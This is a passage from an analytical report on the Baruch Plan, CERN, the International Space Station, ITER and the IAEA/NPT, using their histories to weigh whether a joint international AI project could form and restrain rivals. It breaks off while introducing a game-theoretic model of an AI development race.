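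The Authority's staff would learn much of the remaining information while doing other work. An engineer visiting a licensed power station to give advice would see whether anyone had altered it, and geologists surveying for ore would be well placed to spot a secret mine. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to open the site.

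An inspectorate could keep up by running its own laboratories and a few reactors while countries kept theirs, so the worry about inspectors falling behind does not by itself justify a monopoly. The case for a monopoly rests on removing national rivalry and on the clear warning that an unauthorised mine would give. The distinction matters because the monopoly was the part of the plan that required the most from governments.

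A country might also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the Authority could post little more than a token guard. As a final protection, Barnard and colleagues proposed to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that after a seizure every country could start arming from roughly the same position.

Relying on denaturing was a mistake. Zaidi and Dafoe report that other scientists soon criticised the plan for it, as did General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, and that later experience has not supported the idea. Without denaturing, the power stations that the consultants considered safe enough for national control would have been much more dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run or inspect far more of them.

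Barnard and colleagues left the politics of agreement to others. They wrote that the order and timing of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the controls but would not affect whether the controls worked. They therefore focused on which institution would reduce the danger and wrote little about which one governments would join.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). The proposal kept the Authority and most of the reasoning behind it.

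Baruch's main addition was penalties, which he wanted the treaty to fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Barnard and colleagues had wanted warning signals early enough for other countries to act, "alone or in concert", but had not specified penalties. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a penalty in the Security Council, so Baruch asked them to give up the veto in this one field. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

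Some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a news report from that June. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, argued that it was pointless because once a country had broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch left himself little room to compromise by emphasizing the veto so much in public.

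Wallace was right about enforcement, since punishing a great power would probably have meant war with or without a vote. But the veto was also the Soviet Union's main formal protection against being outvoted in the United Nations, which the United States and its allies dominated.

Baruch also weakened the Authority's proposed control over mines. The consultants had wanted it to own or lease every useful deposit and do all the mining itself. Baruch spoke of bringing supplies under its "dominion" and let the form of control vary with local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as a shift towards private industry.

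### Who would go first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed something close to a pure prohibition. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned making or using atomic weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, countries would have had to destroy their existing weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. The Soviet plan also called for two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to make sure countries kept the agreement.

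| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's speech | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys raw materials and takes control of them | Countries agree a treaty with penalties, then the Authority surveys raw materials | Countries agree to ban the weapons |
| American bombs | The United States stops making them at some later stage | The United States stops making them and disposes of its stock once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
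| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | The Authority runs them | Countries keep them |
| Violations | Other countries decide how to respond | The treaty fixes penalties that nobody can veto | Countries punish offenders, and the Security Council can act subject to the veto |

Each government wanted an order of steps that would protect it if the agreement collapsed halfway. Under the American order, the United States would still have bombs and plants at that point, and it would have learned a good deal about Soviet uranium. Barnard and colleagues openly included among their criteria that a failure should leave a nation "such as the United States" relatively secure. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it had a reliable way to check for a secret Soviet programme.

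Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe list the early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan, but the earlier report by Barnard and colleagues had already made raw materials the Authority's first job, so returning to that report would not have removed Wallace's objection.

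At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Token debate continued into 1948, but the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

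According to the same history, the Soviet reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. But the text of the proposals that Gromyko sent to Moscow that month, now among the Wilson Center's 1946 documents, includes a ban on atomic weapons as an essential part of the control system. The two sides disagreed about whether the ban should come before the controls or together with them.

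### Explanations for the failure

The Soviet bomb programme is the most convincing single explanation for the plan's failure. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the programme, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. These are a diplomat's recollections, but they fit what both governments were doing at the time.

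The United States was reluctant too. It was sending its troops home, and many officials counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. They also expected the American monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The arsenal was much smaller than many of them realised. Zaidi and Dafoe cite an American war plan from January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Secrecy therefore helped lead officials to overestimate what the United States would be giving up.

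Soviet leaders had good reason to fear inspection. A survey of mines and plants would also have served as a list of targets, and some American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. At the end of July 1946, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from the time.

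But the Soviet position on inspection shifted. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal by Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies" inside the Security Council system. Holloway cautions that this approval does not mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or desirable, since the proposal also helped him criticise the American plan while offering a reasoned alternative. The proposal does suggest that the Soviet government accepted the word "inspection" more readily when it expected to keep a veto over the inspectors.

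American domestic politics made agreement even less likely. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, which Zaidi and Dafoe give as one reason he rewrote it. Congress was also fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control domestic atomic energy. That fight probably divided the parties more sharply over international control, and it took up the time of scientists who might otherwise have examined the plan more critically. Many Americans also believed in a single "atomic secret" that their government could guard or give away. Yet a more skilful American delegation would still have faced Stalin's programme and the dispute over who should go first.

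Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think only radically different circumstances could have changed the result. They acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so their conclusion is based on uneven evidence.

The historian Vladislav Zubok leaves more room for chance. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". They count this among the most distant possibilities, but the death of a 66-year-old leader would not have been unusual. If so much depended on one man, the obstacles were less fixed than "overdetermined" suggests. But a friendlier Soviet government might still have refused to hand over its mines.

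The historian Shane Maddock doubts that the Americans made a serious offer at all. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he thinks Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". If he is right, the Soviet refusal is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a sincere proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe don't make that claim about Baruch's motives, but they conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda.

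### A ban, a project, or both

The shared part of the plan was meant to benefit countries, but most of the benefits were distant. Barnard and colleagues expected that the Authority could not license any power reactors for several years. They also quoted a panel of leading physicists who thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool than as a source of power. The Soviet Union could hope to get both the research tool and the power from its own programme, without asking anyone's permission.

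The Soviet Union also expected to have little say in running the international authority. Skobeltsyn predicted that any controlling organisation would "in reality, probably" be American. According to the United Nations record, Gromyko later told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and grew out of a wish for a monopoly. When the commission voted, ten members were on one side and only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining, which gives some idea of how decisions might have gone without a veto.

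Sharing also carried risks for the United States. The Authority could not run its plants without American know-how, which, unlike results in particle physics, could help a rival to arm. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for the negotiations might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

The Soviet counterproposal was much closer to a plain ban, and it failed too, because the United States would not disarm first in return for a promise. Removing the joint enterprise from Baruch's plan would therefore not have saved it, and the case does not support the idea that a prohibition alone would have been easier to agree on.

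Neither government proposed a shared project without a ban in the commission, so it is harder to say whether one could have formed. Some hints suggest it might have been easier. Both sides' proposals included scientific exchange, and an American plan from November 1945, by the science adviser Vannevar Bush, would have begun with a UN agency for sharing research. But Stalin saw such exchange mainly as a way to extract American knowledge, so even this might not have lasted. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is closer to a test of whether such a project could form, because countries could join it without giving up their own reactors.

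The consultants wanted the project to have a monopoly because they thought nobody could enforce a ban without one. A monopoly would have reduced the need for inspection, but it would also have required countries to give up mines, separation plants and many of their reactors as well as bombs. The promised benefits were too small and too far off to make up for this.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the plan failed because countries resisted giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. That was part of the reason, but each government also feared that the agreement would collapse after it had made its own sacrifice and before the other side had. An exclusive project makes this fear worse, because members have to hand over their own programmes before they know whether the joint one will last. A non-exclusive project would have avoided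 this problem but left both countries free to keep building bombs.

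## CERN, the International Space Station and ITER

The United Nations commission on atomic energy failed to reach agreement, but it taught physicists to work with diplomats. Those who attended as experts met almost daily and began asking in private whether governments could help with physicists' own problems. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) traces the laboratory partly to these conversations. Kowarski was a participant who advised one of the diplomats and later ran part of the planning for the laboratory.

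CERN brought together countries that were mostly on good terms. The International Space Station added Russia, which had until recently been the main enemy of the other partners, and the ITER fusion project includes the United States, China and Russia. None of the three requires its members to close their own programmes.

### CERN, from a speech to a laboratory

In 1947 a new accelerator in California began producing discoveries, and European physicists wanted machines like it. By about 1950 no single European country seemed willing to pay for one, but politicians were looking for joint projects that would make European unity visible.

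The two groups came together in December 1949 at a cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing an international institution with more money than any national laboratory. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, to support regional laboratories in fields where one country's effort was not enough.

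The next steps were cheap. Pierre Auger, who directed natural sciences at UNESCO, worked at first with pledges of about $10,000 from Italy, France and Belgium. He recruited physicists as personal advisers instead of asking governments to send delegates, and they had a plan ready before governments received formal invitations. The plan began with a temporary organisation that would spend up to $250,000 on designs. Eleven governments signed up in February 1952, and within three months enough of them had ratified the agreement for it to take effect. Kowarski attributes this speed to the small sum. UNESCO had also invited its members in Eastern Europe, but they did not respond.

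The permanent laboratory was a much bigger commitment. Planners estimated it would cost 130 million Swiss francs over seven years, but by the time governments had to decide, CERN already had staff, designs and a site in Geneva. Excavation began in May 1954, four months before the convention came into force on 29 September.

The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) requires members to pay in proportion to national income, but caps each member's share at 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme. In 1955 and 1956, France and Britain each owed 23.84 per cent, West Germany 17.70 and Italy 10.20. The other eight founders, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, owed between 0.97 per cent (Greece) and 4.98 per cent (Sweden). At its initial rate, France would have paid about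 31 million francs towards a laboratory costing 130 million.

CERN's convention could take effect only after seven countries had ratified it, including Switzerland, and only if their shares of the budget added up to at least 75 per cent. If France had stayed out, every other founder except Greece would have had to ratify to reach that figure. A small country could therefore ratify without worrying that the large ones would stay out and leave it to pay for the project.

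Some of what CERN produces is a club good, a benefit that can be withheld from countries that don't pay for it. A country has no right to take part in an activity it has not helped to fund, and a member that falls more than two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote. But CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them available, so other countries can use them without paying. European governments founded the laboratory anyway, probably because they also wanted their own physicists to build and run the machines.

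CERN's convention rules out military work. The basic programme is two accelerators and related research, with no nuclear reactor. Members may withhold any information they consider sensitive for their security, and may do any nuclear research they like at home.

### What the United States wanted from CERN

The historian John Krige argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that the United States had its own reasons for supporting a laboratory without a reactor. The State Department authorised Rabi's proposal, and Rabi named West Germany as a possible member before it had joined UNESCO. Allied law had barred Germans from applied nuclear physics and from building reactors. A joint laboratory with accelerators would let German physics recover inside an organisation that did only non-military research.

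The French were promoting a reactor, which would have excluded Germany. Replying to critics in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, Krige (2005) says Rabi wanted to suggest that Washington would not look favourably on a reactor.

Krige describes other American motives. The United States had just decided to develop the hydrogen bomb and was drawing physicists back into weapons work, so it would benefit if Europeans did more of the open research. Contacts at CERN could also help American scientists judge what their colleagues in the Soviet Union and elsewhere were able to do.

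Krige's evidence is convincing for Germany, but it doesn't show that CERN steered European physics as a whole away from weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, while it was an observer at the provisional organisation, and France tested one in 1960 as a full member. Kowarski writes that the founders wanted a subject close enough to uranium fission that any success would have a "beneficial influence on the national pursuits". West Germany's restrictions came from the Allied occupation, though CERN may have made them easier to accept.

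Rabi also deserves only part of the credit. In one of the letters Krige was replying to, published in Physics Today as *CERN's Early History Revisited*, a former CERN director general argues that Rabi's speech essentially summarised two earlier European initiatives. Rabi asked whether Marshall Plan money, the American aid for rebuilding Europe, could help start the laboratory, but without success. At this stage the United States mainly offered reassurance that it would not obstruct a European laboratory for nuclear science.

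CERN has 25 member states. Russia was never one of them, but its physicists worked on CERN experiments for decades. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the member states decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. They kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre in Dubna, near Moscow. Losing the Russian teams hurt CERN, but it could carry on without them.

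### How Russia joined the space station

The United States and the Soviet Union had tried to cooperate in space several times. President Kennedy suggested a joint Moon landing in 1963, and American and Soviet spacecraft docked in 1975 (Logsdon and Millar, 2001, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*). In 1977 the two countries agreed to study joint flights to a Soviet space station, but the Carter administration dropped the plan because of Soviet human rights violations and the invasion of Afghanistan.

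By 1993 the United States and Russia both had more to gain from building a station together. The United States had been planning one with Canada, Japan and nine European countries since 1988, but the programme had become so expensive that the House of Representatives voted to keep it that June by only 216 to 215. Russia had years of experience with its Mir station and very little money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, starting from Mir could save up to two years.

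The main obstacle was a Russian contract to sell India two rocket engines that burned extremely cold, or cryogenic, fuel, and the technology to make more. The United States said the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit exports of missile technology, and had imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations involved. Russia was not a member and argued that such specialised engines could not easily be converted for weapons.

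The two issues moved together through 1993:

| Date | Missile exports | Space cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| April | Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin discuss the Indian contract | They agree to cooperate more in space |
| June | Talks on the contract fail, and the United States threatens wider sanctions | Prime Minister Chernomyrdin postpones a visit to Washington |
| 15–16 July | Russia agrees to follow the regime's rules and not to transfer the engine technology | A day later, NASA and the Russian Space Agency agree to study a larger Russian role |
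| 2 September | The two governments sign a memorandum on missile exports | They agree on a joint station, access to the launch market and $400 million for Russian services |
| December | | The station partners invite Russia to join, and it accepts |

Official statements from the time confirm the link. In June a State Department spokesman said the talks on Chernomyrdin's visit were "very directly connected" to the outcome of the dispute, according to a transcript kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In September the White House's *US-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993) said the July deal had "cleared the way" for a wider partnership in space. *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (Pitts, 1993) reported that a senior official ranked the missile memorandum as more important than the space agreements.

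This is a clear case of governments using a shared project to obtain restraint. But the promise was in a separate memorandum that two governments negotiated without Europe, Japan and Canada, so it was a condition of joining and not one of the station's own rules.

The station was also only part of the offer. A July report in the Los Angeles Times (1993) mentioned the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including launches of American commercial satellites on Russian rockets. One specialist Logsdon and Millar consulted thought that most of the hard currency reaching the Russian space industry came from commercial contracts. The $400 million for services was already more than the Indian deal, which was worth about $350 million according to The Independent, though Russia had to do work in return. Russia also faced the threat of sanctions, which could have shut it out of the launch market altogether.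 We can't tell whether a place on the station would have been enough by itself.

### Whether the restraint lasted

Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists to assess the cooperation in 2000, under a NASA contract that left the two editors independent. Most thought the cooperation had encouraged better behaviour on missile exports. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department, and hardly any of the main Russian station contractors had been publicly implicated in serious violations. One specialist reported that some in the American government believed Russia's aerospace industry had made far fewer improper transfers to countries such as Iran than its nuclear power industry had.

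That comparison is useful, but the firms that won station contracts may already have had better prospects in the West, and so less reason to sell to Iran. One of the ten specialists had also helped develop the cooperation while at the White House in 1993. One sceptic in the group called the effect "hardly significant", because the station could employ only a small portion of Russia's rocket specialists and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old. Another doubted that the space programme would ever persuade Russia to end its lucrative relationship with Iran.

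The results in India were mixed. Under the revised contract, Russia supplied seven engines without the manufacturing technology. But The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Indian scientists said they had already received drawings, and FlightGlobal reported that India was speeding up work on its own engine. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until 2014, so the restriction may have delayed India by years, though it's hard to know how quickly it would have succeeded with Russian help. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*, a list of press reports, also includes Russian help with an Indian submarine-launched missile from the mid-1990s onwards. If those reports are right, Russia continued to assist a missile programme while it was building the station.

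The United States had its greatest leverage over Russia before letting it join the space station, and Russia became harder to punish afterwards. One specialist warned that even a short interruption in cooperation could undo changes in the Russian industry, deprive the station of Russian expertise and push Russian firms towards India or China.

China never joined the station. Since 2011 an American law, the Wolf Amendment, has largely prevented NASA from working directly with China. Exclusion did not stop China from building its own station, Tiangong, whose first module it launched in 2021. Some Russian technology had probably reached China anyway. One of the specialists described its Shenzhou spacecraft as clearly an upgrade of Russia's Soyuz. The partners had admitted Russia, a rival, when it was short of money and eager for Western contracts, but they did not admit China, a rival whose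 power was growing.

Russia and the United States kept running the International Space Station together after 2022, when most of their other cooperation collapsed. They had little choice, because the American side depends on Russian engines to help keep the station in orbit and the Russian side depends on American electrical power. CERN had no comparable dependence on Russia.

### ITER and the price of including everyone

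ITER began in Geneva in November 1985, when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed to President Reagan that their countries work with others on fusion. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community started design work in 1988.

The United States left ITER in the late 1990s, when Congress stopped funding the American share, and the remaining partners approved a smaller and cheaper design. The United States rejoined in 2003. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India joined in 2005, after a long dispute over whether to build in Japan or France. The seven members signed their agreement in November 2006, 21 years after the Geneva summit. CERN took less than five years to go from the Lausanne speech to a convention in force.

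The American departure from ITER fits the argument about enforcement, because the remaining partners could carry on with a smaller machine and did not have to punish the United States to protect themselves.

Europe covers almost half the construction cost because the reactor is on its territory, according to an ITER Council press release (2026), and the other six members cover equal shares. Each share is about 9.1 per cent, but members mostly deliver buildings and components instead of money, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. This lets each government spend at home and learn to make the parts. Alexei Likhachev, head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, says Russia restored its superconductor industry to supply ITER, according to Юрьева's November 2026 report, *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*.

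Splitting the work this way makes it harder to build a single machine. According to ITER slides, the latest delays came from late deliveries, quality problems, trouble with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and unrealistic plans. Workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe because of tiny cracks and lift out a section of the reactor they had already installed, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026). Some of this could have happened to a national project too, since nobody has built a fusion reactor on this scale before, but a single government could have ordered all the parts itself.

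ITER once planned a limited first test for 2025, but under the schedule it proposed in 2024, it will instead begin research in 2034. Sözcü puts the total delay since the original plan at about 18 years. According to IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline*, full operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuels for the main fusion experiments, will follow in 2039, and the changes will add about €5 billion. Earlier cost estimates were often around €20 billion, though the total is uncertain because each member pays for its own components.

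Construction has recently gone better. ITER was slightly ahead of its new schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025, according to its Council (ITER, 2025). Engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections in July 2026, almost six months early, as World Nuclear News reported in *In pictures* (2026). They added the seventh in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

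All seven members are still in ITER, despite the war in Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China. Likhachev says Russia never considered leaving. In early December 2026 Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute, said Russia had agreed to take up several management posts, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026). Both men are Russian officials with an interest in making the partnership sound secure, but the ITER Council's own list of members still includes Russia.

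Membership has not stopped anyone from competing. Likhachev also describes a Russian programme to build a national tokamak, the doughnut-shaped type of reactor that ITER uses, and says it could start up in the next decade. Membership requires little of countries outside the project, which is partly why rivals find it easy to stay in ITER.

### The collider that foreign governments did not pay for

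Some scientific projects fail to attract partners. The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in a tunnel about 87 kilometres long near Waxahachie, Texas. The American government chose the design and the site, then asked other countries for money. It hoped for well over a billion dollars but got firm promises for only a small fraction of that. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

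Other governments had good reasons to wait. They had little say over a machine the United States had planned as its own, and CERN's members were planning a rival accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Governments could also expect to read the results whether they paid or not, which is the same free riding problem as in the example of the invented laboratory.

The lack of foreign money was only one reason Congress cancelled the collider. The estimated cost had more than doubled, Congress wanted to cut the deficit, and critics accused the project of poor management. More foreign money would have helped with the first two problems, but Congress might still have cancelled the project.

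The House saved the space station by one vote and voted against the collider the next day. A year later, after Russia had joined, the station won by more than a hundred votes, and Logsdon and Millar credit the Russian partnership with increasing its support. NASA had also redesigned the station to save money, so the partnership cannot explain the whole difference. But unlike the collider, the station had become part of American policy towards Russia. Drawing on CERN, Krige similarly argues that a world accelerator laboratory would have to fit both the scientific and the foreign policy interests of the United States and Europe.

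### Did these projects form because they threatened nobody?

Particle accelerators, space laboratories and experimental fusion reactors give their owners little military advantage, which is perhaps why governments shared them.

CERN's history supports this objection. De Broglie argued in a 1949 message that countries could combine their efforts more easily in science because material and national interests mattered less there. As Kowarski describes it, atomic energy then made governments willing to spend money, but also secretive and inclined to work alone. High-energy physics resolved this dilemma because it was close enough to atomic energy to attract funds but far enough away to avoid the secrecy around uranium.

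Dautry was among those who thought a particle physics programme was too narrow, according to *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, The Scientist's review of a history of the laboratory. Rabi insisted that a reactor would undermine the collaboration, because governments would put their national interests and their private nuclear dealings with the United States first. The founders therefore chose particle physics partly because it was harmless, as the objection claims.

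But they never tested whether a joint reactor would have failed. Norway and the Netherlands started up a small one together at Kjeller, near Oslo, in 1951, so at least two friendly countries could share a reactor. Neither was trying to build a bomb, though, and France, Britain and West Germany might not have been able to do the same.

The space station is a harder case for the objection. Two of the main Russian contractors, Energia and Khrunichev, also built military spacecraft and missile parts. In 1991, American officials had rejected a docking between the Space Shuttle and Mir over worries about technology transfer and national security. Some of Logsdon and Millar's specialists thought the cooperation might improve Russian military research or keep a military industry alive. The United States went ahead because it was more afraid that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their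 skills elsewhere. Rivals can therefore share a project with some military risk if each expects to be worse off without it. Even so, the partners were building a laboratory in orbit. The agreement did not require the United States to share its missile designs, and it restricted what Russia could share with others.

ITER shows that the United States, China and Russia can fund the same machine for decades, but commercial fusion power has been too distant for any of them to gain much by finishing first. A member that expected to have a working power station in five years might share less of its research.

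The collider was as harmless as CERN and still failed, so a peaceful purpose is not enough. Partners also need a say in the design and some benefit they would miss by staying out. These cases don't show whether that would be enough for a technology with large military value. The closest comparison is the failed atomic authority of 1946. A "CERN for AI" that built the most capable systems would be more like that authority than like CERN, because its members could quickly put the results to military or commercial use.

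CERN's small first budget and 75 per cent threshold could still be useful for such a project, as could ITER's practice of letting members build the parts at home. These arrangements help reassure a government that worries about paying for something that never gets finished. They would not reassure a government that expects the project to succeed and fears what its partners will do with the result.

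## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike ITER's research, nuclear power technology can quickly help a country build weapons, but governments still set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, gave the agency's inspectors the job of checking that most countries were not building nuclear weapons. Together the agency and the treaty form a mixed institution that began by helping countries use nuclear power and added most of its limits later.

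### An agency that asked for very little

Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and others give uranium and other nuclear fuel from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would store the fuel and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower told the United Nations that this could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection. His proposal thus postponed the issue of inspection, which was one of the reasons the 1946 plan had failed.

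The Soviet Union at first insisted that countries renounce nuclear weapons before anything else. David Fischer, who took part in the later negotiations and then worked at the agency, describes what happened next in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Fischer, 1997). In May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation. The United States began drafting a statute with seven other countries, including allies and uranium producers, and the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955.

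On 26 October 1956, 70 countries signed the statute. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) called this "truly remarkable" for a subject so close to national security. The statute took effect in July 1957, less than four years after the speech. It needed 18 ratifications, including three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The Western countries could therefore have started the agency without the Soviet Union, which made their threat to do so believable.

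Joining also required little of a government. Its only legal obligation, according to Fischer, was to pay a share of the budget. Under the IAEA statute, the agency applies safeguards to projects it assists. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. The agency can apply them to anything else only if the countries concerned ask it to. A member could therefore build a bomb in a project of its own without breaking the statute.

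### What became of the fuel pool

Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would eventually shrink both superpowers' stocks until neither could launch a decisive attack. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and promised to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20.

Fischer calls the pool a "technical fix" that could not work until the American and Soviet governments had decided to disarm. The Soviet Union had little material to contribute and wanted what it had for weapons. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet arsenal from about 50 to 1,700.

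There was also little demand for the fuel, because competitive nuclear power was further away than Eisenhower thought and uranium turned out to be plentiful. Many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly, so that they could choose who got American material and keep it away from Soviet allies. The United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had signed 26 by 1968. Each superpower wanted the credit for helping its friends, and would have had to share that credit if the fuel had come from a common pool.

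*Looking back* (Fischer, 1987) lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency: reducing nuclear arsenals, distributing nuclear fuel, making sure recipients used the fuel peacefully, and acting as a clearing house for information. When the agency opened, it had no early prospect of doing any of these. A UN conference in Geneva in 1955 had already made most of the information public. The agency worked instead on technical assistance to poorer countries and the use of radioactive isotopes, while its Board argued about who should represent China.

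An organisation can therefore form easily and then lose most of its original purpose. But the IAEA survived, and when the superpowers later wanted an inspectorate, they already had one with a staff, a legal basis and a Board on which they both sat.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Until then the United States had mostly checked its own exports, and a group of Western European countries had its own system. The Soviet Union sent no inspectors, but it required its customers to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel.

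American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. France tested a bomb in 1960, and China tested one in 1964. Fischer writes that from then on the two superpowers shared the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which kept much of the Cold War out of the agency's meetings.

Early safeguards applied to particular supplies. If a country bought a reactor on condition that the agency inspect it, inspectors could visit that reactor but not one the country had built itself. In 1971, after the treaty, the agency adopted a second system that covered all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities.

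### The treaty's exchange

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop weapons technology from reaching any more countries. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper on technology races, describe how other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Several of the objectors could probably have built one within a decade, according to American intelligence. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to offer them something in return. The main articles of the result are these:

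| Article | What it requires | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| I | Countries with nuclear weapons must not transfer them or help others make them | The five recognised nuclear powers |
| II | Other members must not make or acquire them | Everyone else |
| III | Those members accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and exporters supply material only under safeguards | Everyone else, and exporters |
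| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and should share equipment, materials and information for it | Mainly technically advanced countries |
| VI | All members must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming | Mainly the five, with no deadline |
| X | A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Nobody |

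The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They don't have to accept the inspections in Article III, though they voluntarily admit inspectors to some civilian sites.

The treaty was due to run for 25 years from 1970, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to press the five nuclear powers to disarm, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

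Not everyone agrees that the treaty was a trade. The historian Dane Swango points out that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced weapons, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, governments would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of access to technology. Swango himself records that allies and non-aligned states said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. This is good evidence about how the text came to be written, but it doesn't show that civilian help later kept any particular country from building a bomb.

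### A model of trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager ask when such a trade would hold with no authority to enforce it. Their model of AI development has two states, a leader and a laggard, separated by a gap in knowledge. In each period, doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and gives it a probability ν of making a discovery. The research also causes an accident with probability φ, which lowers both states' payoffs by λ. A discovery is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or α/2 to each if both have it.

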